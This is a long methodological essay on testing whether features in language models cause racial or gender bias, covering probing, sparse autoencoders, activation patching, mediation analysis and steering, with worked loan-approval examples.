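Removing the direction that a probe finds for race can change a model's loan decisions even if the model never used race. Suppose the activations contain one number $R$ for race and another, $I$, for income. For some applicants, $R$ and $I$ are both 1 or both −1. For the others, $R$ is 3 and $I$ is −1, or $R$ is −3 and $I$ is 1. The sign of $R$ alone classifies everyone's race correctly, but the closest applicants are only 1 from the boundary. The combination $(R+I)/\sqrt{2}$ also classifies everyone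 correctly and puts them all about 1.41 from the boundary, since $(1+1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(3-1)/\sqrt{2}$ are equal. A probe trained to leave the widest possible gap will therefore mix in income. Removing its direction damages the income information, so loan decisions that depend on income may change.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that had no reason to use a sensitive property, because the property never varied in their training data. For a classifier that judged the sentiment of tweets, the property was the author's race. For another that judged whether a tweet mentioned another user, it was the author's gender. Erasing the property should have changed nothing. But when the property correlated with the correct answer in the data used to erase it, both classifiers ended up below 60% accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that the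 sentiment classifier relied on race.

A paired-name audit avoids part of this problem. Each application appears under both kinds of name, so the two groups have identical incomes and income cannot help a probe tell them apart. But pairing does not separate the race a name suggests from the name's other properties, such as its length.

### What later work adds

Newer erasure methods disturb less of the other information in the model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested two of them. Mean projection removes the direction between the groups' average activations, and LEACE removes whatever a linear probe could find while changing the activations as little as possible. Both passed control tests that the original method failed. Neither can separate correlated properties, though. If two groups differ in income as well as race, their averages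 differ in both, so erasing race also erases some information about income.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, September 2026) studied a probe that predicts from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true. The model had instructions to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. To see which parts of the probe mattered, the paper used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and ranked the features twice, first by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and then by how strongly a small change in each would shift the model's scores for "True" and "False". Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance but still a small minority.

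Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features that ranked high on both lists, which changed 13% of answers. Removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The advantage of the shared features is partly built in, since they were chosen for their influence on the answer. It also shrank on statements that hadn't been used in the ranking, where removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The more telling result is that removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, yet changed fewer answers.

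*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) likewise tests separately whether a probe can extract a property of geometric drawings, whether the model answers questions about that property correctly, and whether changing the activations has any effect.

### What a feature's label shows

A researcher using a sparse autoencoder labels features after finding them, based on the texts that activate them, rather than choosing a property in advance as she would with a probe. To score a label, she can show a language model passages with certain words marked and ask whether the marks fit the label. A high score means the label predicts where the feature is active. Like probing, this procedure doesn't use the output of the model being studied.

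A high interpretability score does not show that a feature results from training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder with the help of Llama-3.1-70B. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models. The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the input words with fresh noise at every position. The scores therefore measure how regularly a feature responds to the text, and features in a random network can also respond regularly.

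Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful of tokens, while those in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A label such as "formal apology", which covers many wordings, is therefore better evidence that the network learned something than a label such as "the word *sorry*". This is a problem for name audits, because an untrained network might also produce a feature that is active on "Washington" and "Jefferson". To show that training produced more than this, an auditor would need the feature to respond to other signs of race as well, such as membership of a Black student association.

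*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the autoencoder. According to the summary in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders with parts frozen at random values performed about as well as fully trained ones at predicting properties from a few features and at editing the model's behaviour.

Even a feature that tracks something important may have no effect on the model's output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained tiny language models on artificial grammars. One model wrote arithmetic expressions, and its autoencoder had a feature that was active exactly when one more term would complete the expression. When they forced this feature to its maximum, to zero or to the negative of its maximum, the model still wrote the correct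 number of terms in all the examples they showed. They got a similar result with a feature for adjectives in a simplified English.

The model must have tracked the count somehow to finish its expressions correctly. It may have stored the count in several places, or the autoencoder's feature may have been a by-product of the real counter. Someone who had seen only the feature's label would have been confident that it controlled the expression's length.

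### Searching among 16,000 features

An autoencoder also gives the auditor many chances to be fooled by luck. Suppose that it has 16,000 features and that none of them has any link to race. She compares each feature's average under the two sets of names and counts a difference as real if its p-value is below 0.05. A test at that level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so she should expect

$$16{,}000 \times 0.05 = 800$$

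hits. The most extreme of them would typically have a p-value of around 1 in 16,000, which would look overwhelming if she reported that feature alone. If 20 features really did track race and she found all of them, they would still make up only about 2.4% of her hits.

She can easily fix this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it to about 0.000003 and keeps the chance of any false hits at 5% or less. Alternatively, she can retest her hits on new names, which should leave about 40 of the 800 false hits after one round and 2 after a second.

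These calculations are valid only if she counts names rather than applications. Suppose her 1,000 applications use 20 surnames from each group, 50 times each. A feature that is active only on "Washington" would differ within 50 pairs, always in the same direction. A test that treats the pairs as independent would give it a very small p-value, even though the feature tracks only one surname out of 20.

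These corrections don't address confounding. If the Black-associated surnames on her list are rarer than the White-associated ones, a feature that responds to rare surnames will pass any threshold, and will pass again on new names chosen the same way.

### Why randomising the name is not enough

An auditor who assigns the names herself rules out confounding, because any difference between the two sets of runs must be an effect of the name. Her experiment therefore shows that the name changes both F and the decision, but it does not show that the name changes the decision through F.

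In the invented loan model, suppose F responds to the race a surname suggests, while another feature, G, responds to how rare the surname is. Later layers use G but not F. The model approves 42% of applications with a common surname and 32% with a rare one, whatever race the name suggests. On the auditor's list, 20% of the White-associated surnames and 80% of the Black-associated ones are rare.

| | White-associated name | Black-associated name |
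|---|---|---|
| Common surname | 336 of 800 approved (42%) | 84 of 200 approved (42%) |
| Rare surname | 64 of 200 approved (32%) | 256 of 800 approved (32%) |
| All | 400 of 1,000 approved (40%) | 340 of 1,000 approved (34%) |

The bottom row is the outcome gap that the auditor observed. F still rises when the name changes, and high values of F still coincide with denials, but F has no effect on the model's decisions. Holding F at its value under the White-associated name would leave approvals under the Black-associated name at 340, while doing the same with G would raise them to 400.

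Random assignment makes the two sets of names comparable, but it doesn't make runs where F is high comparable to runs where F is low, so the name remains a confounder. The torcetrapib trial had the same limitation because it randomised the drug, not HDL cholesterol levels.

Looking for a gradient wouldn't help her much. She could check whether the names that raise F most also cost the most approvals, but those names may be the rarest too. Comparing names of equal rarity would work here, as each row of the table shows, but only because she knows that rarity matters. She could also draw up a better list with equally many rare surnames in each group. The model would then approve 37% under both kinds of name, and the gap would vanish. (A lender that turns down people with rare surnames may still be treating some racial groups worse. But deleting F would do nothing for them.)

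No list of names can balance everything, because names also differ in length, token count, and the age and social class they suggest, and a model may represent properties that nobody has thought of. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a similar problem in an experiment on how models explain their answers. The prompt attributed an opinion to an expert, and the experimenters changed which answer the expert favoured while keeping fixed the answer that the model had to explain. This also turned an expert who agreed with that answer into one who disagreed, so the design could not separate the effect of the expert's choice from the effect of the disagreement. The loan auditor can avoid this problem by leaving the name alone and changing F.

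### When a correlation is enough

Some uses of a feature don't require it to cause anything. A lender might want an alert when an applicant's race can be read from the model's activations, so that a person can review the case. A probe that is accurate on new applications is good enough for that, just as HDL cholesterol is good enough for estimating someone's risk of heart disease. Ravichander and colleagues accept that developers can use probes to learn what information a representation would pass on to another system. The correlation must still hold in use, so the lender should recheck the probe when its applicants or model change.

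Correlations also help the auditor choose which features to test. Intervening on each of 16,000 features in each of 1,000 applications would take 16 million runs of the model. She can instead record all the features during the 2,000 runs of her original audit, rank them by how much they differ between the names, and intervene only on the top 50, which takes another 50,000 runs.

Such a ranking can work better than the probe-only result of Tiwari and colleagues suggests. They ranked features by the angle between each feature and the probe, which ignores how active the feature is. Removing 16 features chosen this way changed 6.1% of answers. When they chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's reading, which depends on activity, removing them changed 17.6%. This selection still used no information about the features' effects on the answer.

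Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and then steered the model with those features to see whether it would write about the topic. They also screened the features with an output score, which estimates how well a feature can steer the model. They were surprised that dropping the score reduced performance only modestly.

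The output score comes from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025). Hoang and colleagues describe that paper as distinguishing input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model receives, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it produces. Choosing features by when they are active can therefore miss those that would produce the desired change.

The two findings may be compatible. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to topics, and in ordinary text a passage about baseball usually continues with more baseball. Training a model to predict the next word should therefore link detecting a topic to writing about it, so a feature that fits the tag closely may well be both an input and an output feature. There is no such link between detecting a Black-associated name and denying a loan. Their method also steered Llama-3.1-8B poorly, so the result may not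 extend even to topics in other models.

A feature that carries the effect of a name to a decision must both respond to the name and affect the decision. The auditor could rank features on each of these separately and start with the ones near the top of both lists, but she would still have to test them, because a feature's effect can depend on the context. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many different contexts and found that the effect on the model's next-word scores seldom pointed in one consistent direction. A feature could respond to names only in applications with a long credit history and affect decisions only in applications without one. It would then rank high on both lists without carrying the effect of a name to any decision.

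## Measuring how much of a bias passes through a feature

How many decisions the auditor flips by changing F depends on what value she gives it and on which runs she intervenes in.

### Five ways to change a feature

If she scales the weights so that $w_1^2+\dots+w_d^2=1$, which affects only the units of F, the formula for the smallest change that sets F to $c$ simplifies to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (c-F(x))\,w.$$

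The standard interventions on a direction differ only in $c$. In the table, $x$ is an application, $x'$ is the same application with the other name, and $r$ is another application picked at random.

| Intervention | Value given to F | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | Do decisions change when F is zero? |
| Mean ablation | $\bar F$, the average over many applications | Do decisions depend on how F varies? |
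| Resample ablation | $F(r)$ | Does it matter that F comes from this application? |
| Patching | $F(x')$ | Does it matter which name F comes from? |
| Steering | $F(x)+\alpha$ | How do decisions respond to a push of size $\alpha$? |

Zero ablation is the easiest ablation to run but the hardest to interpret. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that zero has no inherent meaning for an activation and may be far from its usual value. In the loan model, zero is below the average of F for both groups, so for most applications zero ablation would send the later layers a more "White" signal than White-associated names do.

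If the auditor averages over both sets of names, mean ablation sets F to 1.25 in every run. This removes the difference between the names, but also any other information F carries. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may make a model less likely to choose "is" over "are", even though the neuron has nothing to do with grammar in general. Resample ablation has the same drawback, but it gives F a value from a real application.

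Patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the language and the kind of question the same, while activations from an Italian version of the prompt change the language and keep the landmark. In a name audit, the two runs differ only in the name, so patching F between them transfers only what the name did to F. (Researchers use the term loosely. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, found it applied to ablation and to changes closer to steering, so a reader should check where the new values came from.)

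Steering with $\alpha=1.5$ would shift F by the average difference between the names. This still differs from patching because steering shifts F by the same amount in every application, while changing the name may shift it by 3 in one application and not at all in another. The weakest steering that Tripathy and Buckmann tried on Gemma was five times the average difference, which would correspond to $\alpha=7.5$ here. That would raise F above 4, the highest value any real application produces, in practically every run.

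### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can go in either direction. Suppose the auditor patches F both ways in all 1,000 pairs and gets these approval rates:

| | F as under the White-associated name | F as under the Black-associated name |
|---|---|---|
| White-associated name | 40% | 38% |
| Black-associated name | 37% | 34% |

The original results are 40% for White-associated names and 34% for Black-associated names, a gap of 6 points. Neutralising F in the runs with Black-associated names raises their result to 37%, which shrinks the gap to 3 points. Half of the gap disappears without F's response to the name, and in that sense F is necessary for half of it. Changing only F in the runs with White-associated names lowers their result from 40% to 38%. This change alone produces a gap of 2 points, so F is sufficient for a third of the original gap.

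A feature can pass one of these tests completely and fail the other. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why. Suppose the model denies an application only if both F and another feature, G, are high, and a Black-associated name raises both. Neutralising F then closes the whole gap, but raising F alone creates none. If a high value of either feature is enough for a denial, raising F alone creates the whole gap, but neutralising F alone does nothing because G still produces the denials. An auditor who ran only one test could therefore wrongly conclude that a feature plays no part in the bias.

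Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions noising and denoising. Noising copies activations from a corrupted run into a clean one to test what is necessary to maintain the clean behaviour. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test what is sufficient to restore that behaviour. In a name audit neither run is corrupted, so the labels depend on what the auditor wants to explain. The patch that produced the 37% tests equally whether F is necessary for the loss of approvals and whether F is sufficient to restore them.

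### Total, direct and indirect effects

These comparisons have standard names in mediation analysis. Pearl illustrated mediation analysis with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. In the loan model, the name corresponds to the drug and F to the aspirin.

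Write $Y(\text{name}, F)$ for the approval rate in percent, with $F_W$ and $F_B$ for the values that F takes on each application under its White-associated and its Black-associated name. The total effect of switching from the White-associated name to the Black-associated one is

$$Y(\text{Black},F_B)-Y(\text{White},F_W)=34-40=-6.$$

The natural direct effect is what the switch does when F keeps its original value:

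$$Y(\text{Black},F_W)-Y(\text{White},F_W)=37-40=-3.$$

The natural indirect effect is what happens when the name stays the same and F takes the value it would have had after the switch:

$$Y(\text{White},F_B)-Y(\text{White},F_W)=38-40=-2.$$

The direct and indirect effects add up to −5, which leaves one point unexplained. The missing point is easier to see in the individual applications. The simplest breakdown that gives the four approval rates is this:

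| Applications | White name, $F_W$ | White name, $F_B$ | Black name, $F_W$ | Black name, $F_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | approved | approved | approved | approved |
| 30 | approved | approved | denied | denied |
| 20 | approved | denied | approved | denied |
| 10 | approved | approved | approved | denied |
| 600 | denied | denied | denied | denied |

Thirty applications fail when the name changes, whether or not F changes, and 20 fail when F changes, whether or not the name does. The last 10 fail only when both change. In the runs with Black-associated names, neutralising F makes the 20 and the 10 pass, so F seems to account for 3 of the 6 points. In the runs with White-associated names, changing F makes only the 20 fail, so F seems to account for 2 points.

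Both measurements are correct. The name and F interact, so there is no single "share of the bias due to F", just as you can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an extreme example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither has any effect without the other, so the drug's direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works. Shares also stop making sense when effects oppose each other. If F lowered approvals by 8 points and the name raised them by 2 in some other way, F would account for 133% of the 6-point gap.

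This problem can be hard to see because papers define the effects differently. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) counts the interaction as part of the natural indirect effect, which would make that effect −3 in the loan example instead of Pearl's −2. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026), which looks for gender bias in models that process images, defines the direct effect as the total effect minus the indirect one. With Pearl's indirect effect of −2, this would include the interaction in the direct effect, making it −4. A scheme by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, set out in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, keeps the interaction separate. In the loan example, it gives −3 for the name without F, −2 for F alone and −1 for the two together.

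The auditor should report all four approval rates, since readers can compute the other figures from them. If the bank has to pick one number, it should choose based on what the number is for. Real applicants with Black-associated names have the values of F that go with those names, so the bank would want to know that neutralising F for them would recover 30 approvals but leave the other 30 missing.

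An interaction in approvals can come from the cutoff between approval and denial, even if the model simply adds the name's effect through F to its other effects. Suppose that the score for "approve" leads the score for "deny" by 0.6 on one application, and that the Black-associated name lowers this lead by 0.3 through F and by 0.4 in other ways. Neither change alone would reverse the decision, but together they do. Probabilities cause a similar problem. Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a token's score by 2 can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They generally prefer to measure the difference between two scores, which lets an auditor see small effects and add them up more safely. But she also needs the approval rates, because applicants get decisions.

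### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this method to language models. They studied five versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with between 82 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Their main prompts combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 openings such as "The nurse said that". For each one they measured bias as

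$$y=\frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical pronoun})}{p(\text{stereotypical pronoun})}.$$

After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y$ was about 0.14. A value of 1 would mean no preference. Vig and colleagues then replaced "nurse" with "man", which raised $y$ to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, here $13.1/0.14-1\approx 92.6$. For the indirect effect through a component $z$, such as a neuron, they kept the word "nurse" and gave $z$ the value it had for "man":

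$$\text{indirect effect}=E\left[\frac{y(\text{nurse},z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse},z_{\text{nurse}})}-1\right],$$

where $E$ is the average over all the prompts. For the direct effect they changed the word and kept $z$ as it was.

This total effect differs from the outcome gap in the loan audit because "he" is the right pronoun for a man. A model with no stereotype about nurses ($y=1$) would still have a total effect of 12.1 if it reacted to "man" in the same way. A neuron with a large indirect effect might therefore carry ordinary information about gender instead of a stereotype.

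A second experiment came closer to measuring bias. It used sentences from the Winobias dataset, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". For this sentence, it measured the ratio between the probabilities of two continuations, "was screaming", which suits the farmer, and "was caring", which suits the nurse. The intervention changed "she" to "he". A model with no stereotypes about nurses and farmers should give the same ratio for both pronouns, so the total effect should be zero.

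| Version of GPT-2 | Total effect, professions | Sum of separate neuron effects, professions | Total effect, Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 130.9 | 6.8 | 0.12 |
| Small | 112.3 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 116.0 | 3.5 | 0.77 |
| Large | 96.9 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Extra-large | 225.2 | 2.9 | 1.05 |

A copy of the small model with random weights had total effects of only 0.12 and 0.07, so the effects come mostly from training. The Winobias figures are somewhat inflated because Vig and colleagues dropped the sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. With all 160 sentences included, the small model's effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12. Dropping the loan applications that did better under a Black-associated name would inflate the lender's gap in the same way.

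The WinoBias experiment tested attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine how much each word draws on the words before it. The small model has 144 heads, and changing just 10 of them had as large an effect as changing all of them. The first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. One of the most influential heads linked the pronoun to the stereotypical person in the sentence, and another linked it to the other person. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the 10 matched a total in which some heads partly cancel others.

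For the profession prompts, they looked at neurons at the position of the profession word. In the small model, changing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of those neurons were in the word embeddings (the model's initial list of numbers for each word) or the first layer. This is partly to be expected, because overwriting a word's earliest activations comes close to replacing the word itself.

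The neurons' separate effects added up to much less than their joint effect. In the small model the sum was 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another. But the gap may be partly a result of measuring bias as a ratio, because ratios multiply. If ten neurons each raised $y$ by 60%, their separate effects would add up to 6, but together they would multiply $y$ by $1.6^{10}\approx 110$, an effect of 109, even if no neuron changed what another one does. When effects are small, multiplying and adding give nearly the same result. This fits the findings for attention heads on Winobias, where the sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by between 0.7% and 11.3%.

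The heads' direct and indirect effects also nearly added up to the total effect. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, a shorter version of the paper, calls this surprising in a nonlinear model. To see why the effects added up, Vig and colleagues measured each head's effect twice, once with the original pronoun and once with the other one. This is the comparison that gave 2 and 3 points in the loan example. The two measurements agreed well on average, with a fitted slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, but less closely on individual sentences ($R^2=0.78$). A head's share of the effect on one sentence could therefore still depend on the direction of the patch.

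Two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, showed much the same pattern for attention heads. Results were mixed for BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words. In one version of BERT, the effect looked concentrated or spread out depending on how Vig and colleagues scored the continuations.

### Later uses of the method

Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularising the causal study of language models' components. Other researchers have since applied mediation analysis to how models make verbs agree with their subjects, recall facts and do arithmetic.

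Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used causal mediation analysis to check two methods of removing bias from GPT-2 and BERT. One retrains the model on text with the genders swapped, and the other randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both lowered bias on some measures but not on others. The models changed most in the first two layers, including the word embeddings, where Vig and colleagues had found the strongest neuron effects.

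Studies agree less about where bias is located. According to the review in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a 2023 study of GPT-2 found the attention heads responsible for gender bias mainly in the last four layers, and studies of several other models also pointed to late layers. Vig and colleagues had found those heads near the middle. These studies used different interventions and different measures of bias, so they may have located different things. A claim such as "the bias is in layer 5" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the test used.

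In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the method from single components to sets. They found pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 whose joint effect on Winobias differed markedly from the sum of their separate effects, so a ranking of individual heads can miss the best combination. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they let each component be partly patched, mixing its original value with the value from the other run, and gradually adjusted the mixture until each component was either fully patched or left alone. In one test on the medium-sized GPT-2, this was 229 times faster than adding components one at a time, and the result was nearly as good.

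### Assumptions in medicine and in models

Mediation analysis is much harder in medicine. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* examines how much smoking causes strokes by widening the venules, which are small veins. Researchers using medical records must assume they have accounted for every common cause of smoking and strokes, of smoking and wide venules, and of wide venules and strokes. Randomly assigning people to smoke would rule out common causes of the first two pairs, but not the third. If high blood pressure both widened venules and caused strokes, some of smoking's effect could appear to pass through the venules when it didn't. Adjusting for blood pressure would help only if smoking didn't affect it. Otherwise the adjustment would also remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

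The natural direct effect depends on how often smokers would have strokes if their venules were as wide as they would have been without smoking. Researchers couldn't observe this even in a perfect trial, because nobody knows how wide a given smoker's venules would otherwise have been. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) shows that researchers can't generally work out the effect, even from experimental data, without a further assumption. The assumption is roughly that, among people who are alike on the measured factors, how wide someone's venules would be without smoking is unrelated to their risk of a stroke if they smoked and had venules of some given width.

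In the loan model, the auditor can obtain her four approval rates without these assumptions because she sets both the name and F herself. She can also observe the kind of combination that doctors never see, by running an application under the Black-associated name with F set to its value under the White-associated name.

She still has to assume that F is the right unit. If the model represents the race a name suggests in two directions and F is only one of them, patching F will understate how much of the gap passes through the model's representation of race. Choosing a larger unit does not solve the problem. If she patched every activation in a layer, at every position, everything the later layers receive would come from the other run, so the indirect effect would always equal the total effect and she would learn nothing about how the gap arises. An effect that passes through F may also begin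 in earlier layers, with F only relaying what they computed.

She also has to assume that the patched model is in a state it could reach on its own. In the run that gave 37%, F has the value it had under the White-associated name, while the rest of the layer still reflects the Black-associated one. Each value may be ordinary by itself, but there may be no real application that produces the combination. In that case, the extra approvals could come from the model's reaction to an impossible state. A sensible first step is to check whether F is ever as low as 0.5 under a real Black-associated name, although this checks only one of the layer's several thousand values.

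## The difference between a feature that can change decisions and one that does

An auditor who steers F instead of patching it will often get a more dramatic result. Patching moved the approval rate by two or three points, while a strong enough push might turn nearly every approval into a denial. That makes this argument tempting:

1. The model has a feature that encodes race.
2. Pushing on the feature flips decisions.
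3. So the feature causes the model's racial bias.

Changing a model's decisions by steering F doesn't show that F causes a racial bias. For F to cause one, the model must be racially biased, changing the name must change F, and a change of that size must affect the decisions. Steering doesn't establish any of these conditions, because the experimenter chooses how much to change F.

Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar distinction. *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* (Northcott, 2009) discusses C. Kenneth Waters's distinction between potential and actual difference makers, which Waters illustrates with classic experiments on fruit fly eye colour. Many things can change a fly's eye colour, including whether a certain protein is available. But only one gene varied among the flies in the experiments, and it fully explained why their eyes differed. For Waters, the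 gene was the actual difference maker and the protein only a potential one. Likewise, F is a potential difference maker if setting it to some value would change a loan decision. It is an actual one only if it varies between real applications and that variation explains a difference in their outcomes.

### Mortgage decisions with no gap to explain

Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment shows that a feature's effect under steering can differ greatly from its effect on ordinary decisions. Without steering, Gemma approved applications under White-associated names at nearly the same rate as those under the other group's names. Steering layers 18 to 24 at 40 times the average difference between the groups turned nearly all of 32 approvals under White-associated names into denials.

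Both premises of the argument are therefore true of Gemma, but the experiment can't show what caused a bias that the model didn't display. It shows only one way a gap could arise.

| Model | Gap in approvals | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | None found | Approvals under White-associated names became denials; few denials became approvals |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None found | Decisions under Black-associated names flipped most, and in later layers |
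| Llama-3.1-8B | None found | No reliable flips |

In the reverse test on Gemma, pushing denied applications with Black-associated names towards the White average changed few decisions. If the direction could adjust race both ways, the model should have approved some of these applications. Tripathy and Buckmann infer that the model has a hidden bias that works only one way.

A less interesting explanation is that steering moved the scores, but many were too far from the cutoff for the decision to flip. Tripathy and Buckmann drew 100 pairs at random for steering. Gemma denied 69 of these applications under the Black-associated name, and many of those may have had little chance of approval. Steering could have moved every score by the same amount and still reversed few denials. Comparing the changes in the scores, rather than counting flips, would show whether this happened.

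The answer format may also affect the steering result. The prompt told Gemma to answer A to approve and B to deny, so a push that favoured the letter B would look like a push towards denial. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a large push can trigger one particular answer. In its experiments, strong steering flipped 78 to 99% of decisions, compared with 10 to 30% for a random direction of the same size. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the version of Gemma without instruction training approved every application, probably because A is the more common letter in its training text. Repeating the steering with A and B swapped would show whether it favours denial or the letter B.

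Tripathy and Buckmann's forced choice between two letters has another danger. It ignores the scores of all other tokens, so a model too disrupted to answer properly would still return a decision. At the layers where steering affected Llama, the two letters together had less than half of the probability, so Tripathy and Buckmann did not count Llama's flips as reliable. They suspect that the model's smaller size is the cause, but steering too strongly could have the same effect.

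They found no individual race features with sparse autoencoders, so the first premise depends on the direction alone. They had ranked each autoencoder's features, about 16,000 per layer, by how strongly the features were associated with race after accounting for credit score, income and other details. Information about race may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

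The 22 pairs in which Gemma's decision changed with the name are the best place to look for an actual effect. Patching the race-linked direction between the two runs of each pair would show whether it mediated any of those changes.

### How large a push is

For small changes, F's contribution to the outcome gap is roughly

$$(\text{change in } F \text{ caused by the name}) \times (\text{change in approvals per unit of } F).$$

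If either factor is zero, so is the contribution. The second factor also has to be measured over the values that F actually takes, which are below 4 in the loan model. Suppose the lender has two versions of its model, each with the same 6-point gap, and the auditor fixes F at several values in the runs with White-associated names.

| Value of F | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals, version 1 | 40% | 34% | 26% | 2% | 0% |
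| Approvals, version 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 35% | 0% |

In version 1, each unit of F subtracts 4 points, so the average difference of 1.5 units between the names explains the whole 6-point gap. In version 2, F has no effect within its natural range, so something else must cause the gap. An auditor who tested only F = 40 would get the same result from both versions and learn almost nothing about what causes the gap.

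She therefore needs a dose-response curve, which shows how decisions change as the push grows, with several points inside the natural range. Hill's gradient is the same idea applied to exposures and diseases. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), experimenters currently tune the strength ad hoc, and too strong a push can degrade the model's performance. Someone who wants to control a model can reasonably tune the strength until the behaviour changes, but this can't explain what the model does without the push.

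To compare doses across layers and models, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \text{added vector} \rVert}{\text{average } \lVert \text{activations} \rVert}.$$

Gemma's race-linked difference is about 1% as large as its activations, so the strongest steering had an $\eta$ of about 0.4. That is twice the value Raj used to compare the effects of different directions across layers.

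Neither 0.4 nor the multiple of 40 proves that the push was unnatural, because the average difference between two groups can be tiny compared with the differences between individual applications. If real applications varied along the direction by 50 times the average difference, a push of 40 times that average would be within range for some of them. The auditor has to measure that spread before she can say how large a push is realistic.

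Damage can also go unnoticed. Raj steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal, choosing strengths that kept losses on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning within a set limit. When the limit was 3 points, accuracy on maths problems not used to choose the strengths still fell by 10 points on average, although most individual drops were within the margin of error. The models also got worse at predicting ordinary text, and losses tended to grow with $\eta$.

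Steering both ways along a direction can expose this kind of damage. Raj had a language model grade the steered models' free-text answers for hallucination on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering either way. If the direction controlled how much the model hallucinated, steering one way should have lowered the score and steering the other way should have raised it.

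### Shams and placebos

The closest thing Tripathy and Buckmann had to a sham control was a set of placebo directions built from names within one racial group. These flipped far fewer approvals than the race-linked direction, but they were also much shorter, and Tripathy and Buckmann don't report rescaling them. If a placebo direction were a fifth as long as the race-linked one, multiplying it by 40 would give a push the same size as multiplying the race-linked one by 8. The comparison shows that names from different groups produce a larger average difference than names from the same group, but not that the race-linked direction would flip more approvals than a placebo of equal length.

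In another of their experiments, steering Gemma's late layers had little effect, so they took the race-linked difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24 instead. This flipped every approval at a strength of only 10, which they took as evidence that the late layers contain a real signal about race rather than noise. But the difference grows through the layers, so the one from layer 46 is much longer than layer 24's own, and some of its extra effect may come from length alone.

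Even a random direction can shift behaviour when the push is large. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the language model OLMo towards and away from a category of output labelled "social", at six strengths. At the second-highest strength, a random direction lowered the share of such outputs by 6.6 points. This changes how the results for the real direction look:

| Comparison | Push towards "social" | Push away |
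|---|---|---|
| With the random direction | +23.7 points | −17.8 points |
| With no steering | +17.1 points | −24.4 points |

Pushing away seems to work better than pushing towards when each is compared with the unsteered model, but worse when each is compared with the random direction. The second row is the first minus 6.6 points. Gemma's one-way result could have a similar cause if large pushes of any kind favoured denial. However, the paper tested only one random direction, and another might have shifted the output differently.

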